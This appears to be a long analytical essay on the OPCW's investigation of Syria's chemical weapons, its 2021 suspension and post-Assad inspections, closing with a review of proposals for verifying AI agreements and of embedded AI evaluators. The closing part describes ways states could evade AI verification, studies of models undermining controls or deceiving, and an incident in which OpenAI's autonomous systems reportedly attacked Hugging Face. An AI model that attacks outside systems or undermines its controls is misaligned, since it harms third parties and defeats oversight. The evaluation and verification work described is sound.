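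This largely answered the objection that someone might have tampered with the evidence before the OPCW received it. A forger could pour sarin over scrap metal, but getting it inside closed parts would be much harder. The specialists also found grease in the mixing paddle, as they would expect in a working bomb. A forensic institute confirmed that video filmed on 30 March showed one of the plugs free of rust, while pictures from July showed the same plug corroded. This is consistent with a fragment that was fresh in March and then lay outdoors for months.

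The team also had one laboratory make sarin from two of the DF samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's stockpile. The by-products closely matched those from both Ltamenah attacks and from Khan Shaykhun. The team knew of no other government or group that made sarin in this way. But it put the detailed chemical analysis in a classified annex that only OPCW member states can read, so independent chemists have to take this conclusion largely on trust.

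### Could someone have staged the sarin attacks?

An armed group might have stolen Syrian bombs or sarin, but this was hard to argue because Syria insisted that it had always controlled its stockpile. Syria also said that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000s, or converted them to conventional bombs and used them. The OPCW had been unable to verify what happened to about 2,000 chemical bombs that Syria said it had converted.

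The investigators also asked whether a group could have staged an attack using contaminated fragments from an old weapons testing range. They found one range where Syria had tested munitions with sarin up to 2009, and fighters close to Islamic State had reached the area in 2016 and early 2017. But the investigators obtained information that Syria had tested the M4000 with mustard agent, not sarin. The 24 March attack also received almost no publicity, which would be strange if a group had gone to so much effort to stage it.

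One of the team's arguments against staging was weak because it treated poor handling of the evidence as a sign that the evidence was genuine. The team reasoned that a group skilled enough to fake the attack would also have secured the fragments and had independent experts sample them quickly. The closed plugs and the flight data are much stronger reasons to reject the staging theory.

### Ltamenah: what the team left open

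The team was more cautious about the attack of 25 March, when a cylinder of chlorine broke through the roof of Ltamenah's underground hospital. A surgeon who was operating at the time later died. Witnesses and spotters described a helicopter coming from Hama air base, and no opposition force had aircraft in the area. A forensic institute estimated that the hole was about 60 centimetres wide and the cylinder was 38 centimetres wide. But the medical expert could not say with high confidence from the records that chlorine had caused the symptoms. The team blamed the air force but named no unit. It had received information that the Tiger Forces were involved, but not enough to confirm it.

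The team did not say who had ordered the attacks either. It thought such attacks required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, and it had information that on 21 March Republican Guard officers had passed on orders to prepare weapons for the defence of Hama. But it could not establish the chain of command for these attacks. It removed individual names from the public version and gave them to member states in another classified annex.

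Readers cannot check everything the team published. It often wrote that it had "obtained information" without describing the source, as when it reported that Shayrat was storing chemical weapons in March 2017. Some of this information came from governments, which may have had good intelligence but also had their own interests. The finding against the 50th Brigade would still hold without these passages, because it depends mainly on the flight data, the fragments and the sarin.

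### The 90-day demand and the suspension

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said it was now up to the OPCW, the UN Secretary-General and the international community to decide what to do, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The Secretary-General sent the report to the Security Council a week later, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020). Russia could veto any penalty there, so any action would have to come from the OPCW's own members.

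On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue in its original declaration. Twenty-nine members voted for the decision, one more than the 28 it needed. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, and nine members abstained.

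Syria had met none of the demands by the 7 October deadline, and the OPCW reported in May 2026 that it still had met none. The demand to resolve outstanding issues was unrealistic, since the Declaration Assessment Team had failed to do so in six years and some issues depended on records that might no longer exist. But Syria could have identified a storage site or explained what had happened to its M4000 bombs within three months if it had wanted to.

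On 21 April 2021, nine days after the IIT's report on Saraqib, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Abstentions mattered again, because the decision would have fallen four votes short of the required two-thirds if they had been counted. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. No member had received this penalty before. Syria remained bound by all its obligations under the treaty. It was to regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had met the demands made in 2020, but members restored them in 2026 by a different process.

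Losing its votes in the OPCW humiliated Syria publicly but did little to punish it. Syria's side was usually in the minority there, and nobody cut its trade or arrested its officers. The OPCW's members could act without Russia's consent, but they could impose only mild penalties.

### How the evidence reaches prosecutors

The 2018 decision requires the Secretariat to preserve evidence for criminal courts, which can punish individuals, and to provide information to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which the UN General Assembly created in December 2016. The IIIM collects and analyses evidence of crimes in Syria and prepares files for national or international courts that have jurisdiction, but it is not a court and cannot charge anyone.

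The IIT organised its work with this in mind. It records who has handled each item, keeps its files on computers not connected to outside networks and logs every change. Professional translators check the interpretation of its interviews against full transcripts. The team uses information from witnesses only with their consent, and it normally gives material from outside sources the OPCW's highest level of confidentiality.

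It can also share more with the IIIM than it publishes, including the names of individuals it has identified. Prosecutors would still have to prove each person's role beyond reasonable doubt, and a defence lawyer could challenge fragments that spent months outside OPCW custody. The team found no fingerprints on the filling plugs from Ltamenah, but it kept a swab for possible DNA testing, which may become more useful if investigators find suspects.

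## What inspectors found after the fall of Assad

While Assad was in power, the OPCW could show that Syria's declaration had gaps, but it could seldom explain them. His government fell on 8 December 2024. Four days later, Director-General Fernando Arias said he was concerned that Syria might have left significant amounts of chemical weapons out of its declaration, and that the Secretariat could not verify what had happened to other weapons Syria had declared (OPCW, 2024).

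The new authorities had no reason to keep the old government's secrets, so inspectors got free access and could at last test these doubts. They have found undeclared bombs, rockets and chemicals, which counts against Russia's claim that the Secretariat had kept the case open only for political reasons. But the 19 issues outstanding when Assad fell were all still open in September 2026.

### The inspectors return

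Arias visited Damascus on 8 February 2025 with members of the Declaration Assessment Team (DAT), the Fact-Finding Mission and the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). Assad's government had never recognised the IIT, but the new authorities accepted the mandates of all three teams, the OPCW reported that November. The DAT went to Syria in March and April.

On 1 June 2025 the Secretariat created the Office of Special Missions, which took over the work of the three teams. The merger had practical advantages, because a former weapons officer might know both what Syria had failed to declare and which unit had carried out an attack. But it combined work that most members supported with the naming of culprits, which some still opposed. In September 2026 China's delegate told the Security Council that the Office's accountability work went beyond the treaty and should end with the Syrian case,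 according to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

The Office sent teams in June, August and September 2025, and from 23 October the OPCW again had a continuous presence in Damascus. Cooperation was slow at first. In October the Secretariat asked for documents and for interviews with people on a list of former programme staff. By late November it had received a few pages about two sites and had met nobody on the list. Weak administration is a better explanation for this than obstruction, which the same delay would have suggested under Assad. Syria named contacts for its new National Authority only on 3 November and began handing over boxes of documents in January.

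On 17 March 2026 the OPCW withdrew its staff because of threats in the region. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, links the withdrawal to the American and Israeli war against Iran, which had begun on 28 February. A new team arrived in early May and made the most important finds so far.

### More than 100 suspected sites

Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons. The Secretariat has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved, including military facilities, airfields and research centres. The new authorities could do little to narrow the list, because they did not know which parts of the programme their predecessors had left undeclared. In March 2026 the OPCW said it had begun a comprehensive reassessment, including a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

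By late November 2025, inspectors had visited 19 locations, four declared and 15 suspected, and had taken six samples. Six months later, the OPCW reported totals of more than 20 locations and 19 samples, and said Syria might have to declare at least four of the places visited. According to a UN summary, Syria's delegate said in June that there had been 32 visits, but inspectors can visit the same place more than once.

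The inspectors visited some 20 locations in 14 months, and at that rate they would need about six more years to see the rest. Syrian teams have been examining sites too. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said in late 2025 that they had inspected 23 of about 100, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*. Many of the sites are dangerous, and the Secretariat wants safety arrangements agreed before it sends anyone.

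The documents may prove as valuable as the visits. A shortage of original records had been one of the DAT's main obstacles, so these papers are probably the best hope of resolving the outstanding issues. Inspectors had collected more than 6,000 documents by November 2025. The authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes on 15 January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, on 4 March. In June Syria put the total at more than 60,000 pages. As of May, the Secretariat had not yet reported what it had learned from them.

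### Buried barrels and missing cylinders

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. On 11 January 2026 the inspectors took four more samples from the barrels, which revealed a second agent. The Director-General did not name the agents or the site in his May report, or say how much the barrels held. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from October 2025, mentions evidence of a nerve agent at a previously undeclared site, which may have been this one.

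The barrels are stronger evidence than most of the DAT's samples, because a buried barrel containing a warfare agent is far less likely to have an innocent explanation than a trace in a laboratory. But the barrels' condition fits dumped waste better than a reserve the army meant to use, so they do not show that Assad's government had kept a usable stock.

The other find, 75 undeclared cylinders, disappeared before anyone could establish what they were. Inspectors visited locations around Aleppo from 27 to 29 January 2026. The cylinders went missing from a location the Secretariat had been told about. The Syrian army command opened an investigation, and Syria later shared preliminary findings with the Secretariat. In September China's delegate urged Syria to learn from the unauthorised destruction of steel cylinders suspected of being chemical weapons, probably the same ones, and to keep officials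 with no role in the work away from suspicious chemicals.

The Aleppo cylinders were lost even though the Secretariat had reminded Syria on 10 December 2025 to keep suspected sites intact. Many people had suspected a cover-up when Assad's officials sent munition remnants to a smelter and later reported that the Douma cylinders had been destroyed. The Aleppo case shows that even a government with good reason to preserve evidence can lose it. This makes an accident slightly more plausible in each earlier case, though a whole series of accidents is still hard to believe.

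### The munitions of May 2026

The team that arrived in early May visited several undeclared locations in the northern coastal area and central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. It also found chemicals and related equipment, which the Secretariat was still analysing when it reported later that month.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that the rockets were the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* in Arab News. In September the US delegate said the munitions awaiting destruction were empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets.

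The M4000 bombs matter most for the earlier disputes because they contradict the Assad government's claim to have destroyed or converted them all by November 2013. They also support the IIT's report on Ltamenah, and investigators can now compare the fragments found there with complete bombs. The surviving bombs do not show who bombed Ltamenah in 2017, but they make it much harder to argue that the air force had none left.

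Russia was not persuaded. In June its delegate told the OPCW's supporters to "cool their ardour" and said investigators should examine the finds without political bias. In September he pointed out that armed groups had repeatedly controlled large parts of Syria, and that Islamic State had used chemical weapons. The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026) quotes his demand for "clear, verifiable evidence".

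He has a point about custody. Syrian reconnaissance teams had reported in November 2025 on two locations that might contain undeclared chemical weapons, after talks about sites near Latakia, on the northern coast. If these were among the places inspectors visited in May, people working for Assad's former enemies had been there about six months earlier. Syria's delegate stressed the leading role of national experts in the discovery. A defence lawyer could use this to challenge the evidence, and the OPCW should publish the history of each site when it safely can.

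It is very unlikely, however, that the whole find was planted. Someone would have had to obtain dozens of munitions of the old government's designs and distribute them among several sites, along with thousands of pages of documents. Armed groups without aircraft also had little use for air-dropped bombs. The rockets are weaker evidence against planting, because a group could have captured them and fired them from the ground.

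Syria has also arrested 18 people, including senior military, political and technical officials, over alleged roles in the weapons programme, according to Arab News. In September Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, said his country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

### From discovery to destruction

Syria had to declare the munitions once inspectors had found them. In June 2026 it amended its declaration to include another production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, and the empty munitions. It also declared two storage facilities, at Al-Qutayfa and Homs, where it was keeping the new finds.

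In July the Executive Council approved inspection arrangements for both stores and a detailed plan for verifying destruction at Al-Qutayfa. An OPCW team went there in August, checked that the inventory matched the declaration, and verified the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. The process took about three months from discovery, whereas the DAT often waited years for an admission.

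The bombs were also the easiest items to destroy. They belonged to Category 3, the treaty's class for unfilled munitions and related equipment, so Syria could destroy them mechanically without neutralising any poison. The buried barrels and the nerve agent ingredient will be harder. Denmark's delegate said that by September the Syrian military had found further precursors and other materials.

In November Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, told the annual Conference of the States Parties that Syria had made "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). At the same meeting, on 23 November, Syria's minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh, announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage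 des armes chimiques*, reported the speech for SANA, Syria's state news agency, and added that inspections had uncovered weapons and equipment that the old government had not declared. The "missile" may have been one of the rockets found in May, since Arabic uses the same word for missiles and rockets.

Equipment can be as important as a bomb, because inspectors could learn more about how the programme worked from a mixing or filling unit than from another empty casing.

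### Destroying weapons where inspectors find them

The 42 bombs appear to have followed the treaty's usual procedure, in which a state moves its weapons to a declared store and destroys them at an approved facility. A leaking shell or a corroded barrel might not survive a journey by road, so on 8 October 2025 the Council adopted decision EC-110/DEC.1. It allows Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy remnants where they are found, under a faster procedure.

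In May 2026, more than seven months after the decision, the Secretariat and Syria were still working out the details of a destruction plan and how inspectors would verify it. The destruction method has to protect staff and the environment and preserve evidence of chemical attacks. Destroying a bomb also destroys its serial numbers, residues and other clues, so inspectors need to photograph, measure and sample it first, and prosecutors may want some parts kept.

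Russia's delegate complained that the Council had adopted the decision too quickly and called it a dangerous precedent that could undermine the treaty. The worry is reasonable in principle, because a less cooperative government could use rapid destruction to get rid of evidence, and the Aleppo cylinders show what can happen when inspectors are absent. But the decision covers only exceptional cases and requires verification. Leaving unstable chemicals in the ground while officials complete the normal procedure would also be risky, particularly where armed groups might find them.

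### Syria regains its vote

When the Conference suspended Syria's rights in April 2021, it required Syria to meet the three demands that the Council had set in 2020 before regaining them. Syria had met none of the demands by May 2026, but the Council restored the rights anyway on 9 July.

| Demand of 2020 | Position around July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Declare where Syria developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah in March 2017 | Not met in May; Syria declared another production facility in June, but Nakamitsu did not link it to those attacks |
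| Declare all remaining chemical weapons and related facilities | Partly met by the June amendments; the search continued |
| Resolve every outstanding issue in the original declaration | 19 of 26 still open |

On 28 November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", adding that the decision set no precedent. Syria therefore no longer had to finish the work, only to convince the Council that it had made enough progress. The Council restored the rights by consensus, which included the United States and China. Britain and France, long among the Assad government's sharpest critics, co-sponsored the decision, and Russia's delegate later welcomed it.

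This was a sensible change. The suspension was meant to press a government that had used chemical weapons and hidden part of its programme. After that government fell, keeping the suspension would have punished officials who were opening the sites. The new government also lacked the old one's knowledge, so it could hardly resolve every outstanding issue quickly.

But the members gave up what little formal pressure they had while much of the work was unfinished. If cooperation weakens, suspending Syria again will take another two-thirds vote. And although the members declared the case set no precedent, the next state to lose its rights will surely cite it. The best reply would be that Syria had replaced its government as well as making new promises.

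### How the earlier doubts look now

The finds confirm that Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete and that the Secretariat was right to keep asking about it. Syria had already admitted the declaration was incomplete by amending it 20 times, so the finds are new mainly as physical proof, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) argues. Inspectors have now seen the bombs and no longer have to infer undeclared weapons from contradictions between documents.

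Britain's delegate went further in June and called the discovery proof that Assad had actively tried to deceive the world. Deception is the most likely explanation, because Assad's government had told the OPCW specifically what had become of its M4000s and had stood by that account for years. An army losing track of a few shells would not explain that. One branch of the military may still have hidden bombs from the officials who dealt with the OPCW. The captured documents and the interviews with former staff may show who knew about the bombs.

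In 2024 Britain said Syria had failed to account for hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors have reported empty munitions, some barrels and a nerve agent ingredient, but no stock near that size. The missing material may still be hidden, or Syria may have used much of it in tests and attacks or destroyed it without keeping records.

Nineteen issues were outstanding when Assad fell, and 19 were still outstanding in September 2026, after 18 months of inspections with the new government's cooperation. The Secretariat has been concentrating on finding new sites, and it has thousands of pages to read before it can resolve the old issues. Even so, Assad's obstruction cannot have been the only problem. Some of the people who knew the answers have presumably died or fled, and some records may never have existed. Critics who said in 2024 that a few issues might never be resolved now have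 a stronger case.

### Whether a challenge inspection would have found the sites

A request for a challenge inspection has to name a place, and the finds do not show that any government knew the right one while Assad was in power. The Secretariat has not said where its information about the 100 or more suspected sites came from or when it received it. Governments missed an opportunity to request an inspection if member states supplied precise locations before 2024, but not if the information came from documents and former staff after Assad fell.

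A challenge inspection based on suspicion alone would probably have found nothing. By November 2025 inspectors had visited 15 suspected locations and thought that at least two undeclared ones might have to be declared. At that rate, a government choosing at random would have needed seven or eight inspections on average to find one such place. Each inspection that found nothing would have helped Assad's government present itself as the victim of harassment. Good intelligence would have improved the odds, but these inspectors also had advantages that a challenge inspection lacks, including help from the authorities, months to prepare and interviews with people who no longer had to fear Assad's security services.

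A challenge inspection at the right place might well have found the rotten barrels, but it could easily have missed the empty bombs. Syria would have had a day or more before it had to record traffic leaving the site, and in that time it could have loaded dozens of bombs onto lorries and driven them away. Digging up the barrels and removing all the contaminated soil would have been much harder.

### Evidence that inspectors may never recover

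Israel carried out several air strikes on suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Flatoff quotes its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, as saying the aim was to keep weapons away from "radicals". The fear was understandable in the first days, when nobody knew who would control the depots. But bombing a depot can scatter toxic chemicals and destroy the records and residues that would show what was stored there, so inspectors who find nothing at a bombed site cannot assume it was empty.

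The strikes also suggest that Israel thought it knew where some of the remaining weapons were. Israel has signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it, so it could not have requested a challenge inspection. It could, however, have given the locations to a member that could request one. It is hard to tell now whether its information was correct. Katoub said in late 2025 that strikes had damaged some of the contaminated areas Syria was trying to secure. Olabi told the Security Council in September 2026 that repeated Israeli attacks had at times halted the work and forced inspectors to cancel visits.

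Katoub told Arms Control Today in May 2026 that he did not believe Syria would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration", partly because of the strikes. His government wants the case closed and so gains from lower expectations, but he is probably right, given how many munitions Assad's officials claimed to have used up or scrapped without adequate records. The Council will then have to decide how much uncertainty it can accept. The only standard it has set is its 2020 demand that Syria resolve every outstanding issue, which Syria may never be able to do.

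## Proposals for inspecting suspected violations of AI agreements

As of December 2026, no international agreement gives inspectors the right to examine AI development. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that governments at the first global AI safety summit, in November 2023, recognised the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". A year later, the White House told the State Department to form a strategy for international AI governance. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports that Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

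Companies have come closest to a commitment on inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not give any state the right to inspect another's laboratories.

Researchers have gone into much more detail than governments, but their ideas are still some way from a treaty text. Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that arrangements acceptable to both countries would need further research, testing and talks with the authorities.

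### What an agreement might limit

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider limits that states might place on training runs and data centres. States might ban large training runs, in which a developer uses thousands of chips to build a new model, or allow them only under licence. They might also cap the size of data centres. The size of a training run is usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

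At a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, read logs of the chips' activity, add up the site's computing power and look for signs of tampering. At a chip factory, they could estimate output from the floor area or the number of machines that print circuits. At an AI company, they could review code and interview staff.

A state might hide hardware, alter the logs or move the project to an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. Moving the project would be like keeping chemical weapons in an undeclared bunker, because inspectors who visit only registered developers would miss it, however good their tools.

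### Borrowing the challenge inspection

Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections like the OPCW's, made at short notice when a violation is suspected, but discuss them in only one sentence. They don't say who could request an inspection or who could stop it, and they leave the powers of an AI inspectorate to future work. They acknowledge that on-site methods may depend on the suspected state's permission. To protect secrets, they would let inspectors see enough to rule out a forbidden training run, but not enough to learn exactly what the chips were doing.

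Their companion study, *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), describes the OPCW's rules more fully, including the three-quarters vote needed to stop an inspection. It calls the power to conduct challenge inspections "crucial" to the chemical treaty's effectiveness. That claim is hard to support because no member has ever requested such an inspection. The right to request one may have deterred some governments, but the study offers no evidence of this.

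The same study suggests that an AI agreement might reserve permanent seats or extra voting power for the leading AI nations. This could help persuade the United States and China to join. But if the extra power covered votes on inspections, the two states with the most AI activity to inspect could use it to shield themselves. The chemical treaty avoids this by excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection.

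### More access, or better equipment

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the technical tools for checking AI agreements are not ready, but that physical access can often take their place. A chip could one day prove its location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but only if nobody can extract the secret key it uses to identify itself. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now, if states let them in.

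They would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 5,000 would need about 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten such clusters working together without losing efficiency would need about six days, and none would look exceptional on its own.

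Tracking chips would also let inspectors compare a state's declaration with manufacturers' production and sales, because only a few factories can make advanced chips. The OPCW had no such check in Syria, where its Declaration Assessment Team (DAT) had to reconstruct the chemical weapons programme largely from records and witnesses that Syria controlled. The comparison would be weaker for chips that were smuggled or sold before tracking began.

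One proposal needs no access to a developer's code. Inspectors would let a group of chips, 128 for example, exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Another proposal is to rerun part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust. This would protect secrets only if such a data centre existed.

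In their executive summary, Scher and Thiergart set no rules for demanding or stopping an inspection. They say that monitored countries would have to participate, so a state could block the checks by withdrawing its cooperation. Their approach starts with a self-report that inspectors then confirm, which is closer to the chemical treaty's declarations and routine inspections than to its challenge procedure.

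The 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, relies more on equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, such as efficient training across scattered sites and AI use by militaries and intelligence agencies. One scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked. This separate centre would run computations that test compliance without exposing the underlying data.

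With this equipment in place, states could check compliance without waiting for an accusation. But Harack and colleagues note that cooperative verification needs the active participation of both states. A government could block it by refusing to install the hardware or to let the other side examine it, just as it could block an inspection by refusing to admit inspectors.

### Automatic triggers

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published through Uppsala University in Sweden, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari deal directly with the problem of who makes the accusation. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In two-party treaties, the states nearly always inspect each other. In treaties with many parties, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms use inspectors from an institution, and these inspectors rely on remote monitoring eight to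 nine times as often as states inspecting each other. The figures are useful as a record of what negotiators chose, but they don't show which arrangements caught cheating.

The group proposes a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with three parts:

- a global monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with data that operators volunteer
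- on-site inspections after an anomaly or a member's request, plus routine visits to the largest facilities
- a challenge right that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically, so that no state had to accuse another

Their reason for the third part is that formal challenges have gone unused "when a violator has a great-power patron". Syria had such a patron in Russia, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not challenged states without one either, so the treaty's record cannot show that a patron is what prevents challenges. Russia's protection also mattered mainly after an investigation, when the Security Council considered penalties, and an automatic trigger would not change that. In an AI agreement, the suspect might be the United States or China, which would need no patron.

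Even so, the proposal would remove an obstacle, because no government would have to make a formal accusation. An inspection would go ahead unless someone intervened, rather than only when someone requested it, as is the case now. The DAT worked a little like this when the Secretariat opened a new issue because of an unexpected chemical in a sample, without a complaint from any state.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as an anomaly. As an invented example, suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every month and one of them is cheating. At a sensitive setting, it wrongly flags 1 per cent of checks on innocent data centres, or about 120 a year, and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the cheat during the year. A stricter setting reduces the false alarms to 0.1 per cent, or about 12 a year, but also reduces the chance of catching the cheat to 50 per cent. Any real system would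 face a similar choice, and engineers could not make it alone. A government with many data centres would have to host most of the mistaken inspections and would probably want the stricter setting.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives a historical example of the same choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were at issue because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical measurement. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

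Members would have to keep lowering the threshold for training runs as dangerous models came to require less computing. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a run one-eighth the size of the original threshold could produce an equally capable model. A state that benefited from the existing threshold could delay each revision. Daley also points out that models can gain abilities from extra computation when people use them, with no new training run to detect.

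Automatic triggers therefore move the political decision to whoever sets and revises the threshold. This is an improvement if members agree on the rule before they know which states will trigger it. A government will accept a general formula more easily than it will accuse a particular ally, and it will find it harder to dismiss an alarm under a formula it signed. The advantage shrinks with each revision, because members can then see whose data centres a change would affect. It disappears if the suspected state can veto revisions or withhold the data the trigger needs. A state could withhold data because some of the network's data would be voluntary, and exporters and grid operators answer to their own governments.

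An alarm also has to lead to access for inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers and how to put the access rules into practice. The access problem is at least as serious as the calibration problem. The OPCW ordered inspections at two Syrian air bases, which also needed no accuser, but none had taken place by May 2026.

The Uppsala group says that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because a cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. OPCW inspectors have had to make a comparable judgment about chlorine, so the group overstates the difference when it contrasts AI with sarin, which has no civilian use. The difference in recruitment looks harder to overcome. The group puts the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000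 to $3 million.

### The secrets an inspection reveals

Daley sets out a different design for an agreement between the United States and China. Each state would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of them. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. Because the secretariat would start the process, again neither state would have to accuse the other. Daley does not say whether one government could overrule the secretariat, and if both had to approve each request, the suspected state could veto it.

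He points out that the records that reveal a forbidden run could also show how fast a country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its research. He wants a system that separates the finding on compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. This is a stricter requirement than managed access under the chemical weapons treaty, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would work against a hostile government.

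Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. If analysts can infer more from each piece of data, the inspected state will want to share less. That leaves the other side with more doubt, so it asks for more access. Domestic opponents can use the remaining doubt to argue that the whole agreement is unverifiable. Daley proposes joint testing before negotiating positions become fixed, so that each side knows what a method can detect and what sensitive information it reveals.

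### Syria as a warning about an "IAEA for AI"

Altman and others have suggested modelling an AI institution on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Wasil uses Syria to qualify this idea. He writes that the OPCW could investigate Syria and suspend its privileges, but that Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. He concludes that inspectors can supply trusted information but cannot replace the support of powerful states.

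The conclusion is sound, but several details differ from the treaty and the OPCW's records:

- **Membership.** Wasil writes that the OPCW can remove a member. Article VIII of the treaty rules this out. The Conference can restrict or suspend a member's rights, as his study with colleagues correctly states.
- **Notice.** He describes a challenge inspection as launched within 12 hours of notification. Twelve hours is the minimum warning of the location before inspectors land, and they may wait days longer to get in.
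- **The finding against Syria.** He dates it to 2021. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) had blamed the Syrian air force a year earlier, and 2021 was the year of the suspension.
- **Russia.** He writes that Russia lost its seat on the OPCW. It lost its seat on the Executive Council and remained a member of the organisation.

Wasil also omits that, after Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism, the OPCW's members voted to continue its work themselves. This larger omission affects the lesson he draws, because someone designing an AI institution from his account would learn that a veto can stop enforcement, but not that members can sometimes keep an investigation going without the Security Council.

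These proposals draw on the challenge inspection but barely mention the teams that did this work, though the OPCW has used their methods for more than a decade. Wasil and colleagues mention fact-finding missions once, as one of the OPCW's tools, and discuss neither the DAT nor the IIT. Daley, the Uppsala group and Wasil's article on the IAEA mention none of the three.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

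Inspectors who are already on site don't need anyone to request a visit. The Uppsala group recalls that under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

In late 2026 two American AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but these arrangements are voluntary. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's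 conclusions, but the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce taking part on different terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

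In September, Altman had promised employee-like access, and critics said the programme fell well short of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme as voluntary but thought the company was retreating from its pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

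The restriction on interviews resembles the DAT's trouble in reaching the senior leaders of Syria's weapons programme, since in both cases the party under examination influences whom the examiners can question. The cases differ in that OpenAI invited the evaluators in, and nobody has shown that it is hiding a violation. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

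Evaluators with a standing presence can catch problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Evaluators who stay for months can also learn what normal work looks like, which helps them notice changes.

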